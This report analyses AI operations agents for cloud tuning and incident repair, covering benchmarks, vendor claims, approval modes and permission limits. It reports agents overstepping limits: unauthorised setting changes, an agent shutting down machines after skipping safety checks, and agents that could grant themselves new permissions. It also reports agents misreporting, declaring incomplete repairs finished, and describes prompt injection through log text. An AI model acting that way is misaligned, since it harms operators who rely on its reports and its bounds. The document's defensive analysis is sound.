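*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard and tests newer models. Its 20 tasks run on live Kubernetes clusters hosting a workplace chat system (with 45 services), an online shop or business-management software. The researchers record how each application performs when healthy, then introduce a fault through its configuration, code or running state while simulated users keep sending requests.

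The agent works for up to an hour from a separate container. It can read metrics and logs but can change the system only through tools chosen for the task. After it finishes, traffic continues for three minutes while the benchmark measures successful requests, latency and errors, all of which must return to the healthy range.

A separate safety test then restarts the repaired service or triggers the fault again to check whether the repair lasts. It also checks that the agent changed only what the task allowed and left protected data intact. An agent fails the task, with no partial credit, if it restores service unsafely, for example by emptying a queue of customers' messages, granting overly broad permissions or blocking traffic. The grading uses no language model. The researchers confirmed that a known correct repair passes each task and that doing nothing fails it.

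The best configuration passed 64.3% of attempts. Averaged over all its reasoning settings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 59%, at an average model cost of $3.28 per attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% at $2.00. Spending more doesn't reliably produce better repairs. For example, xAI's Grok 4.7 cost $6.27 per attempt and passed only 26%. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, moving from the lowest setting to the highest multiplied the cost by 2.3 but raised the average success rate only from 39.2% to 43.8%.

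Fu and colleagues analysed 1,948 failed attempts out of 3,000. That total implies a 35% success rate, which doesn't fully match the average of about 38% across their figures for individual models. An attempt can appear in more than one row below.

| What went wrong | Failed attempts | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| The fault or the damage it had done remained | 809 | 42% |
| The repair didn't survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 | 40% |
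| The agent finished while the service was still outside its healthy range | 756 | 39% |
| The agent changed something the task didn't permit | 448 | 23% |
| The agent ran out of time or steps | 317 | 16% |

Of these results, the unauthorised changes most closely resemble tuning accidents. The researchers recorded which setting was involved in 439 of them. In 261 of these cases, the agent changed a setting in a different part of the system from the fault, and in 51 it changed a protected PostgreSQL server setting. In another 57, it chose the right setting but moved it past the permitted limit. Some agents fixed a connection pool, the set of database connections that an application keeps open, and then raised its size above the permitted limit.

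Agents usually found the remedy quickly but often misjudged whether it had worked. They took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 55% of attempts they carried out every step of the known solution, but only 59% of those attempts passed. Some agents stopped while a backlog was still draining or damaged records were still causing errors. Others kept making changes until they broke a safety rule. When agents made no further changes after the full repair, 70% of attempts passed, compared with 53% when they kept adjusting.

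An agent's report that it has finished is also weak evidence. On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the known repair in 595 attempts. They declared 549 of those attempts complete, but only 15 of the 595 passed. A tuning agent that did the same would report improvements that disappear at the next restart.

Incident-Arena's sample is narrow. Thirteen of its 20 tasks use the chat system, which the researchers built, and each model had only three attempts per task at each setting. Fu and colleagues say this leaves the order of the two leading models uncertain. The benchmark is more useful for learning how agents fail than for choosing which model to buy.

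A 2026 study by de Castro and colleagues suggests that an agent's success depends heavily on its tools. In the study, language models tried to repair faults in the core of a 5G phone network running on Kubernetes. Balasubramanian reports that giving the models tools to inspect and act on the live system raised their average success rate from 10.9% to 61.1% over 900 experiments, while a larger model alone didn't guarantee success. However, Fu and colleagues list only three tasks for the study's benchmark, so the experiments cover few kinds of fault.

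Databases look harder. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a 2026 test on live PostgreSQL systems in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. They also cite a study of failures in systems made of many small services, where models chose an invalid recovery action for 39.5% to 62.0% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly. An agent that correctly identifies the shop's database problem may therefore still be too unreliable to fix it.

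### What operators report from production

Production reports cover real incidents but usually lack a controlled comparison. The most specific report comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese video company with over 200,000 small services and more than 400 million daily users. *KRCA* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds which service caused a failure and what kind of failure it was, but doesn't repair anything.

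KRCA starts from the operation that raised the alarm, follows its calls to other services, and keeps the services whose errors or delays rose at the same time. It then arranges each suspicious service's abnormal measurements in a diagram of possible causes and effects, and language-model agents check the links. The diagram helps because a model given too many measurements produces false connections. In a study of 20 incidents, a model's accuracy fell from 100% to about 30% without guidance as the number of abnormal measurements grew, but stayed above 60% with rules about possible causes.

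Over more than six months in production, KRCA cut average diagnosis time by 77.3%. In a test on 300 real failures, its top answer identified the right service 88% of the time and the right failure type 79% of the time.

A 77.3% cut in diagnosis time shortens the whole outage by a smaller percentage. *Diviner* (2026), a paper on another diagnostic agent, notes that the time to end an incident also includes coordinating people and carrying out the recovery. If diagnosis takes one hour of a two-hour outage, this cut would shorten the outage to about 74 minutes, a 39% reduction.

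If the Kuaishou figure compares the periods before and after the agent was introduced, a change in the kinds of incident could also explain part of it. In the several thousand incidents that the *Diviner* paper analyses, the median time to end an incident varied more than tenfold with the cause, so a run of simpler faults could make any new tool look effective.

Balasubramanian describes three more agents in production:

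| Agent | Period | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| XiHe | 12 months, over 3,000 incidents | Time to find the cause down 25.8%; 94.6% accuracy |
| OncallX | Not given in the review | Responses in 21 seconds; triage in 4 seconds |
| DualLane | Over a year | 96.5% accuracy in offline tests; 7.1% agent-induced errors |

DualLane's 7.1% is one of the few published figures for errors an agent caused in production. The review doesn't explain what the percentage is a share of or how serious the errors were, so a buyer can't convert it into a number of outages. XiHe's time saving was much smaller than KRCA's 77.3%, so KRCA's figure may not be typical.

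Balasubramanian cautions that every production report on the four agents comes from the operator that built the agent, and that nobody has independently replicated the results. Companies also have little reason to publish results from failed deployments.

### What AWS claims

AWS's figures for its DevOps Agent deserve less weight than these. AWS reports that customers and partners who tried the preview saw up to 75% shorter resolution times, 80% faster investigations and 94% accuracy in finding root causes. The figures are customers' reports passed on by the seller. "Up to" describes the best result, and the announcement doesn't give the number of incidents, the typical result or the test for a correct root cause.

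AWS's named examples concern incident response rather than tuning. They compare a measured time with an estimated one, as nobody investigated the same incidents without the agent for comparison. Western Governors University resolved a disruption in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours, a 77% reduction. Zenchef, a restaurant-software company, finished an investigation in 20 to 30 minutes, compared with one to two hours by hand. AWS calls that roughly a 75% reduction, but those ranges allow anything from 50% to 83%.

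Published accuracy figures for these agents often lack a baseline. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) criticises the figures reported for open-source assistants because they come from live use and aren't compared with results from the same tool with its language model switched off. Without that comparison, a buyer can't tell whether the agent helped or the incident was easy. The paper doesn't examine AWS's product, but the published evidence for that product has the same gap.

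Customers also have to weigh the time saved against the price. InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* reports that the agent was free during its preview and that AWS now charges for each second it works. Corey Quinn, an economist who advises companies on cloud bills, joked in the article that "invoices go from minutes to hours". The article also reports that developers on Reddit asked who is accountable when the agent makes a mistake.

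AWS suggests that new customers have the agent reinvestigate an incident from the past 30 days. This is an easy way to start, but the agent may find the answer in a ticket or chat message written after the incident, so the company should first remove its access to those records. A better test would run for several months. The company would randomly assign each new alert to engineers working with or without the agent, and compare the total time until customers had normal service again.

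### What the tests leave out

Incident repair always starts with something broken, and an agent that does nothing in Incident-Arena is guaranteed to fail. A tuning agent usually watches a healthy system, where leaving the settings alone is often the best decision. Neither SREGym nor Incident-Arena includes cases that reward that decision, so an agent could score well on both and still make hundreds of unnecessary changes to the shop's systems.

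The tests are also short. Incident-Arena monitors a repaired system for three minutes, so it would miss a memory setting that fails during Friday's peak. Short tests can also miss the combined effect of many small changes made over months of tuning, each of which may be harmless when tested alone. None of these tests covers several clouds at once. Incident-Arena runs each application in a cluster on a single rented AWS server, which leaves out the mismatched measurements, transfer charges and separate permissions that the shop would face.

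Rare, expensive errors are the hardest to measure. If each change independently has a probability p of causing an outage, the chance of making n changes without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

An agent that has made 1,000 changes without an outage could still have a true outage rate as high as 0.3% per change. At 20 changes a day, it would make 7,300 changes a year and, at that rate, cause about 22 outages. An agent could therefore complete a vendor's trial of 1,000 changes without an outage and still cause too many outages to be acceptable in regular use.

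### Working out the net benefit

A buyer can combine these figures in a simple monthly sum:

net benefit = savings − model cost − review cost − (changes × chance of an outage per change × cost of an outage)

Suppose the shop's systems cost $40 an hour, or $29,200 a month, and tuning saves 10% of that, or $2,920 a month. The agent makes 100 changes a month. Each change costs $3 in model use, close to GPT-6 Astra's cost per attempt in Incident-Arena. An engineer earning $90 an hour spends ten minutes reviewing each change, which costs $15. An outage costs the shop $20,000.

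The table compares this plan with one that drops the review and one that keeps it but makes only the ten most valuable changes each month. Those changes are assumed to deliver three quarters of the savings.

| Each month | 100 changes with review | 100 changes without review | 10 changes with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | $2,920 | $2,920 | $2,190 |
| Model cost | $300 | $300 | $30 |
| Review cost | $1,500 | $0 | $150 |
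| Left to cover outages | $1,120 | $2,620 | $2,010 |
| Outage rate at which the agent breaks even | 1 in 1,786 changes | 1 in 763 changes | 1 in 100 changes |

The shop can tolerate the highest outage rate if it makes fewer changes. It gives up $730 in savings, but the rate it can tolerate is almost 18 times higher than with 100 reviewed changes. Dropping the review saves $1,500 a month, but one extra outage per 1,333 changes, an increase of 0.075 percentage points, would cancel out that saving on average.

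An estimate of the agent's value has to compare its savings with those of the best simpler alternative. If an ordinary forecasting autoscaler would save 7%, the agent adds only 3%, or $876 a month. Under the plan with 100 reviewed changes, the model and the reviewers cost $1,800, so the shop would lose money by choosing the agent over the autoscaler, even if the agent never caused an outage.

The gain from faster diagnosis should be calculated separately, because an agent can provide it with read access alone. If the shop has one serious incident every two months, loses $100 a minute during it, and restores service 20 minutes sooner with the agent's help, it gains an average of $1,000 a month before the agent's fees. An agent with only read access can't make a bad change, but a wrong diagnosis can still mislead engineers.

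The shop also has to find out whether its agent causes outages rarely enough to break even. Under the plan with 100 reviewed changes, it would need about 5,400 changes without an outage, or four and a half years, to show that the outage rate is below 1 in 1,786. If testing each change on a small share of traffic kept the cost of a bad one to $1,000, the break-even rate would rise to about 1 in 89, which the shop could check in less than three months with about 270 changes.

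## Deciding which changes need a person's approval

In the online shop's monthly calculation, reviewing 100 changes cost $1,500, more than half of what the tuning saved. One review can prevent an outage that costs far more, but only if the change is risky and the reviewer notices the risk. The shop therefore has to decide which changes an engineer should approve first, which the agent may make alone, and which it must never make.

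### How approval works in Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent has a review mode and an autonomous mode. In review mode, it shows Approve and Deny buttons with a proposed fix, such as restarting a slow application. Microsoft's *Run Modes* recommends review mode for production systems and autonomous mode for test environments and trusted recurring tasks.

The default settings don't quite match that advice. A new agent starts in review mode, but each scheduled task and each incident response plan (instructions for handling a type of alert) starts in autonomous mode. The plan's setting overrides the agent's, so the shop could leave its agent in review mode, add a plan for slow applications, and later discover that the agent has been restarting production systems without approval. Someone has to check the setting on every plan and task.

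Review mode also covers less than its name suggests. The Approve button appears only for operations on Azure infrastructure, including Kubernetes commands. The agent can send an email or query an outside data source without it. Customers can control other actions with rules that allow a tool, deny it, or make the agent ask first. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* explains how these rules combine, and a few of the details are easy to miss:

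- An "ask" rule makes the agent wait only in review mode. In autonomous mode, the system approves the request automatically.
- A rule that denies delete commands in the shell doesn't cover a Python script that deletes the same resource. Python needs its own rule.
- Any user can add an "allow" rule for a single conversation. It overrides an "ask" rule and skips approval even in review mode, unless an administrator has denied that tool for everyone.

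The third detail matters because Microsoft otherwise separates requesting a change from approving it. According to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, first responders should get the Standard User role, which lets them request a change, but only an Administrator can approve it. This stops a tired engineer from approving their own request at 3 AM, but it may mean waking a manager. Microsoft suggests the single-conversation rule as a temporary override for the engineer on duty. If the rule works as documented, people who can't approve a change can remove the need for approval. A buyer who relies on the separation should test it with a Standard User account.

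Microsoft's engineers describe a stricter arrangement in a post about rebuilding the product, in which the agent reads freely, waits for approval before any change, and can't delete anything. The documentation, however, describes an autonomous mode, and this mismatch is another reason to test how an installed agent behaves.

### How much freedom organisations give their agents

Most organisations seem to use agents more for advice than for action, although the surveys are getting old. *Intelligent Operations*, a Microsoft-sponsored white paper from HBR Analytic Services, cites a June 2025 study by the consultancy Information Services Group in which 45% of agentic systems advised people who made the decisions and 25% acted fully independently. The study covered all kinds of business, and IT operations made up 52% of the uses. It predates the general release of AWS's and Microsoft's operations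 agents.

The white paper also cites a survey of 406 IT leaders by 451 Research, in which 74% said their companies used generative AI in IT operations. Half used it for monitoring and 49% for security scanning, but only 35% for configuration and 23% for provisioning (setting up new servers and other resources). These figures don't show how many companies let AI change anything without approval, because the 35% would include a company whose engineers ask a model to draft configuration files and then check every line.

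More recent figures, from programming agents, show people granting much more freedom. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions with its programming agent started with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point switched the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. These users may be more careful with live systems, because a mistake on a programmer's laptop usually does less damage than one on a production database. But many people who approve production changes also use programming agents, and they may bring the habit of skipping checks with them.

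### A rule for sorting changes

Whether a change needs a person's approval usually depends on whether and how quickly it can be undone, how many systems or users it could affect, how soon any harm would show, and what would be lost while waiting for an answer.

If nobody can reliably undo a change, only a person should be able to make it. The agent can act alone when undoing the change takes seconds or minutes, few users would notice a mistake, and any harm would show before the agent made its next change. Other changes need a person's approval, unless waiting for it is likely to do more harm than the change could. In that case, a person should set limits in advance and let the agent act within them.

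| Change | Time to undo | Who it can affect | When harm shows | Cost of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the scheduler time slice on one web server | Seconds | Users of that server | Within seconds | A small gain, lost many times a day | Agent acts alone |
| Add web servers during a surge | Minutes | The budget and the database behind the servers | Within minutes | Customers give up and leave | Agent acts within limits |
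| Raise the sorting memory on the main database | Seconds, if the database is still running | Every customer | Perhaps not until the next peak | Slow reports | Approval |
| Remove one of four web servers | Minutes | Every customer | At the next peak or failure | A few dollars | Approval |
| Restart the main database to enlarge its cache | Another restart | Every customer | At once, or at the next peak | Usually little | Approval, at a quiet hour |
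| Delete a database | Hours, if a backup works | Everyone who uses it | At once, or months later | Storage fees | A person does it |

The changes in the first and third rows each alter one number, and the commands look equally harmless. The third needs approval because too much sorting memory can crash the database that every customer uses, while a bad time slice slows one server for a few seconds. A rule based only on the type of command would treat the two changes alike.

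Agents need limits on adding servers because it can become expensive. The HBR white paper describes two employees whose experimental agents each ran up a cloud bill of $300,000 within a couple of days. The limits should also take the database into account, since every new web server opens more connections to it.

Removing a server can look safe for weeks. If the shop's four web servers run at 70% load, three may still meet the latency target. If one of those three then fails, the other two would each need to run at 140%. The change lowers the next bill but does harm only when something else goes wrong, so an agent that checks its results after an hour won't detect the harm.

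Whether a change needs approval can also depend on the evidence available at the time. Microsoft's engineers describe an agent that was supposed to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent found a past case in its memory where shutting down had been safe, and went ahead. It had permission to shut the machine down but lacked evidence that doing so was safe. The engineers are now building a separate program that scores each proposed action by what it does, what it affects, and whether the evidence is current, and sends doubtful cases to a person. They call this the least settled part of their design. The shop can already use a simpler version, in which ordinary code requires approval whenever a measurement that the change depends on is missing or out of date.

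### When a review is worth its cost

The shop can check the rule with some arithmetic. Asking for approval pays when

chance of harm × chance the reviewer catches it × loss > cost of the review + cost of the delay

Suppose 0.5% of a certain type of change would cause harm, and a reviewer catches 60% of the harmful ones. If each harmful change would cost $40,000, a review saves on average

0.005 × 0.6 × $40,000 = $120

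If the loss would be only $2,000, it saves

0.005 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $6

A 15-minute review by an engineer earning $90 an hour costs $22.50. The first type of change is therefore worth reviewing unless the delay costs more than $97.50. The second type isn't worth reviewing, because even a reviewer who caught every harmful change would save only $10.

The number of changes also limits human review. If an agent makes 400 changes a day, reviewing each for 15 minutes takes 100 hours, which would occupy about 13 engineers full-time and cost $9,000 a day. The organization would have to shorten the reviews, review fewer changes, or have the agent make fewer.

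This calculation can be badly wrong when many changes fail together. Suppose a larger company's agent applies one new setting to 100 servers, and each change has a 0.5% chance of causing a $2,000 loss. None of these changes is worth reviewing on its own. If the failures are independent, the expected loss for the whole set is $1,000, and six or more servers would fail only about once in 80,000 such rollouts. But the servers run the same software, and the same model chose the setting for the same reason, so if the setting is wrong for one server, it may well be wrong for all of them. In the extreme case, where either every server fails or none does, the expected loss is still $1,000, but there is a 0.5% chance of losing $200,000 at once. The real loss would probably be higher, because no healthy servers would be left to take over the traffic.

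The company can avoid this problem by reviewing the whole rollout as a single change. If a fault has a 0.5% chance of occurring and would cost $200,000, a review with a 60% chance of catching it saves $600 on average and costs $22.50. The 0.5% estimate may also be too low, because a fault that affects every server once in several years may never have appeared in the records the company used to calculate it. If a change could cause a loss the company couldn't survive, the company should require approval or forbid the change, however small the average loss. The law may also require human oversight even when a review costs more than it is expected to save.

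### How often reviewers catch bad changes

The 60% catch rate was an assumption, and research since the 1980s gives reason to doubt it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the easy parts of a job and leaves people with the hard parts. People are bad at watching a system that nearly always works, and when it fails they have to take over using skills they no longer practise. Later experiments found that people who rely on an automated aid miss problems it doesn't report and follow its wrong advice. In a 2010 review of that research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both experts and novices make these mistakes, and that training doesn't prevent them.

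Anthropic has measured something similar with its programming agent, whose users approve 97% of its permission requests. That rate alone proves little, since most requests are probably safe, so the company had a research firm run a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

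These rates change the arithmetic for the $40,000 loss considerably:

| Share of harmful changes caught | Value of a review | After paying $22.50 for it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $120.00 | $97.50 |
| 13.6% | $27.20 | $4.70 |
| 5% | $10.00 | −$12.50 |

Anthropic published the test to explain why it was replacing these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Someone who spends 15 minutes on a request should do better than someone who clicks through it in seconds. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is a good reason to send each reviewer fewer requests.

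People did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Its 113 participants had no software background, and each supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven. They had good reason to stay alert, because they saw only 18 requests, in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were wrong. In a tuning agent's queue, perhaps one request in 200 is harmful, so the shop's situation is closer to the one in Anthropic's test.

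A reviewer also needs the right information, and a command often doesn't contain it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent approve everything automatically, and in 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the approval request didn't explain what the command would do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action.

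An approval request for the shop's sorting memory might read only "Set work_mem to 64 MB", which looks harmless. A more useful request would add that the database accepts 400 connections, that they could claim about 25 gigabytes between them, and that the server has 12 gigabytes free. With those figures, almost any engineer would reject the change. Papapanagiotou (2025), in slides for the SREcon conference, proposed that every change by an operations agent should come with a preview of its effects, a reason and a link to a ticket before a person confirms it. Ordinary code should supply the connection count and the free memory, because a model that proposes a bad change may also omit the figure that would reveal the mistake.

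Microsoft advises customers to start in review mode, watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and then switch to autonomous mode for the kinds of change they always approve. Starting gradually is sensible, but the fact that people always approve a change is weak evidence that it is safe. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests. They found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the consequences of a mistake, and they warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users admitted choosing "Always Allow" just to stop the requests.

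A month of approvals is a short record, even with a careful reviewer. If the shop has approved 40 changes of one kind and none caused harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 7%. Before letting the agent make those changes without approval, the shop should check what they did during at least one weekly peak and consider how much harm the worst one could have done.

### Letting a second model review the changes

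Another model can check hundreds of changes a day without fatigue. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test where people caught 13.6%. An earlier version did less well on real mistakes by the agent, missing 17% of 52 cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, the agent making 400 changes a day would have one or two good changes blocked daily.

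A check of this kind looks for actions the user didn't authorise, but bad tuning changes are often authorised. Anthropic's model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the commands' output, partly so that hostile text in a file can't influence it. It therefore couldn't check how much free memory the shop's database server had. A model that reviews tuning changes needs that data, and some protection against text an attacker might have put in the logs. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

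### The dispute over agents as first responders

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Boris Tane (2026) argues that agents should answer alarms before people do. His company sells software for this purpose. Because human attention is scarce, he writes, companies set alarm thresholds high to avoid waking engineers for nothing, so they miss early signs such as a 3% rise in p99 latency. An agent could investigate every such sign and call a person, with the evidence already collected, only when it met something new. It would usually deliver its fix as a pull request, a proposed change to the code or configuration that an engineer accepts or rejects, though Tane's diagram also shows automation applying some fixes directly.

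Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026). He accepts that agents will repair many faults, but worries about incidents that are too complicated for them. An agent that can handle many situations has to be complex, and its complexity makes the whole system harder to understand when something goes wrong. Tane expects an agent to call for help when it meets such an incident, but Hochstein expects it to keep trying and make matters worse. Engineers would then arrive late and have to work out what the agents did as well as what originally broke. They might even have to counteract changes the agents are still making.

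Tane's essay came first and doesn't answer this directly, but it suggests two replies. First, if fixes arrive as pull requests, the agent can't make an incident worse until somebody accepts one. Second, the present arrangement has its own problems, since engineers lose sleep over false alarms and real incidents last longer while a person searches through dashboards. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an engineer who heard at 10 PM that about 44 tests weren't running. He asked Claude instead of investigating himself, which he says would once have taken an hour. Claude found that the tests had disappeared when a feature was switched on that morning. This is one success that Anthropic, which sells Claude, chose to publish, and missing tests don't affect customers the way a failing database does.

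The main disagreement is about whether an agent can tell when a problem is beyond it, and so far the evidence favours Hochstein. In the Incident-Arena tests, agents that had made only part of a repair nearly always declared the job finished, and an agent that does this won't call anyone for help. Tane has the better case on investigation, where agents already save time and a mistake doesn't itself change the system. The shop could start as he advises, by giving an agent read access, having it investigate the noisiest alarm for two weeks, and comparing its conclusions with the engineers'.

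Pull requests don't fully solve the problem. An engineer who accepts a fix at 3 AM is reviewing it when people review worst. Tane wants engineers to judge the work instead of doing it, but they mostly learn how to judge a database repair by repairing databases. This is Bainbridge's problem again, and the loss of skill would take years to show.

### Approving classes of change and checking samples

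A company can approve a whole class of changes in advance, rather than reviewing every change or none. IT departments have long done this for routine work, and they call these standard changes. For example, the company might let the agent set the scheduler time slice between 2 and 10 ms, on one web server at a time, at most 20 times a day, and only when no incident is open. An engineer can reasonably spend two hours setting those limits because they apply to thousands of changes.

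People seem to take broader decisions more seriously. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect a preference for a different approach rather than concern about safety.

Rules written in advance can also fail, as Yan's experiment showed. Before the simulated day began, each person in one group set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than people who decided on each action separately. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved most of the unwanted actions when the agent asked. The shop's engineers know more about their systems than Yan's participants knew about AI agents, but they could make the same mistake. Most rules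 should therefore be a clear yes within limits or a clear no, and "ask" should be kept for the few changes that someone will have time to examine.

Sample checks then show whether the limits are right. Reviewing 20 of the 400 daily changes at random takes five hours instead of 100. If 1% of the changes have a fault that a reviewer would recognise, the chance of finding at least one in a day is

1 − 0.99^20 = 18%

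After ten days it is 87%, but by then the agent has made about 40 faulty changes. Sampling can correct a bad rule, but too late to stop a particular bad change, so this kind of approval suits only classes of changes that are easy to undo.

The shop should also test its reviewers, much as Anthropic did. It can tell them that tests happen, then occasionally queue a proposal with a known fault and an Approve button that does nothing, and count how many the reviewers catch. For a change with a 0.5% chance of a $40,000 loss, a $22.50 review saves more than it costs only if the reviewer catches more than about 11% of faults. If reviewers catch fewer than that, the shop needs to send them fewer or clearer requests.

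Engineers also need practice working without the agent. The shop could have them handle all the alarms themselves one week a month, or investigate an incident before they read the agent's conclusion. Some incidents would last longer, but the engineers would still know how to repair the database when the agent couldn't.

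## Limiting, staging and undoing changes

Once an organization approves a class of changes in advance, nobody reviews each change before it runs, so software has to keep the agent within the approved limits, try each change first where it can do little harm, and reverse the ones that go wrong.

### Why a rule in the prompt isn't enough

The shop could write "always keep four web servers running" in the agent's prompt, and the model would nearly always follow the rule. But during a long investigation, thousands of lines of logs, manuals and earlier results also influence what the model does, and it may miss the rule or treat the case as an exception.

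Small error rates also add up over many steps. At AWS's re:Invent conference in December, its chief executive, Matt Garman, described an agent with a 0.1% chance of error in each of 1,000 steps, according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. The chance of finishing without an error is

0.999^1,000 = 37%

Garman rounded this to about 35%. The calculation assumes that a single error ruins the job. That is too pessimistic for most work, because agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, but it is fair for forbidden actions such as deleting the database, where one error is enough to ruin the job.

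Text in logs can mislead an agent too. Logs record text from outsiders, such as what a visitor types into a search box. A language model can't reliably tell that text apart from its instructions, so an attacker who gets a sentence into a log may be able to steer the agent. In VentureBeat's *aws goes beyond prompt level safety with automated reasoning in agentcore*, AWS's Richardson says the company put its policy checks outside the agent because of such attacks. Logs can also mislead an agent unintentionally, for example when an old error message recommends a drastic fix that no longer applies.

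A separate program should therefore enforce the limits and hold the credentials for making changes. The agent sends its requests to this program, which checks each one against the rules and either carries it out or refuses it. The agent must not be able to give itself new permissions or edit the program or its rules, so the rules can't be kept in a code repository that the agent can write to.

### Any permitted command, or a short list of settings

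Azure SRE Agent and TuxBot take nearly opposite approaches to limits. According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, the Azure agent can run any action in Azure's command-line program that its permissions allow, such as restarting an application, resizing a server or changing a network. The exceptions are delete and remove commands and anything involving Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and encryption keys. The agent also does not change any resource that an administrator has marked with a ReadOnly lock. Otherwise, its permissions depend on the roles that the customer grants. An agent with the Contributor role on a group of resources can manage everything in the group.

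One of Microsoft's examples of a write command creates a role assignment, which gives an account new permissions. An agent allowed to create role assignments could expand its own permissions, so the shop should never give it that right. The block on deleting applies to commands, but a Python script needs its own rule. A custom role without delete rights closes this gap, because Azure would then reject the request however the agent made it.

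TuxBot's model has no command line and can only propose values for listed knobs, which ordinary code then checks. By contrast, when Liargkovas and colleagues gave an agent a terminal during a database test, it switched off processors, let Linux hold much more unsaved data in memory, changed the whole machine's tuning profile and rewrote its disk-scheduling settings.

The Azure agent can take a wide range of actions, so it can deal with faults that nobody foresaw. But nobody can list everything it might do, so its safety depends on its roles and on whoever approves its requests. With TuxBot, an operator can read the full list of possible changes before the session starts, and each is to a setting that software can restore. But TuxBot can't help with anything off the list, so it couldn't have fixed the shop's slow report unless someone had added PostgreSQL's sorting memory to it and written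 the checks.

An agent limited to a short list can also still choose bad settings from it. In Liargkovas and colleagues' evaluation, every tuner applied its changes through the same checks, yet MLOS chose disastrous settings for Xapian, all of them permitted values. A short list limits what an agent can break, but other protections are needed to limit how long the damage lasts. The short list is still the better starting point for tuning, which mostly means adjusting known settings repeatedly. The wide reach suits incident repair with an engineer present.

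### A separate identity on each platform

The agent should have its own account on AWS, Azure and the database server, rather than use an engineer's. The shop can then set narrower limits for the agent than for its staff, see in the logs which changes the agent made, and shut it out without locking out a person. Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) reports Garman's view that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, and that many jobs call for fewer. Tuning is one of those jobs, since a database administrator's permissions include deleting the database, which tuning doesn't require.

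At re:Invent, AWS announced IAM for Agents, an extension of Identity and Access Management, its system for controlling permissions. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* reports that the extension gives every agent, and every sub-agent that an agent starts for part of a task, a verifiable identity with its own credentials. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* adds that the identity is cryptographically verifiable and means an agent no longer has to use a human employee's permissions.

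Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes AWS's preview of these identities. Several agents can share one IAM role, which makes it hard to tell their actions apart. AWS now gives each agent an identity based on evidence from the service that runs it. Customers can use that identity in their access rules, and can see which agent did what in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log. The preview supports only agents on AWS's Kubernetes service or Bedrock AgentCore, its agent platform, so the shop would need another way to identify an agent on its own hardware.

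An agent on AWS also needs access to the other platforms. AWS lets programs on its cloud identify themselves to other clouds and self-hosted applications with short-lived tokens, which avoids storing a permanent password that an agent could leak (AWS, 2026). A newer feature in preview, the IAM Credential Broker, stores the original credentials and issues short-lived tokens for Azure, Google Cloud and other services, according to ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場*. A user approves access once, and the broker renews it automatically. This is convenient for long tasks, but one hijacked AWS identity could give an attacker access to several clouds for as long as the renewals continue.

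These tools verify the agent's identity, but the shop still has to decide what the agent may do on each platform. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that she doesn't think the industry has fully solved the problem of governing agents across clouds as one environment. Some of this work is easier, though. Since version 15, PostgreSQL has let an administrator grant an account the right to change one named setting, so the shop can allow its agent to change work_mem and nothing else. PostgreSQL won't cap the value at, say, 16 megabytes, so a small program in front of the database has to enforce that limit.

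### Read access before write access

An agent should start with read-only access and get write access later, one kind of change at a time. AWS's DevOps Agent uses a separate "elevated role" for changes that a user asks for. When it runs code during an investigation, it uses an isolated environment where a proxy allows only read operations on AWS.

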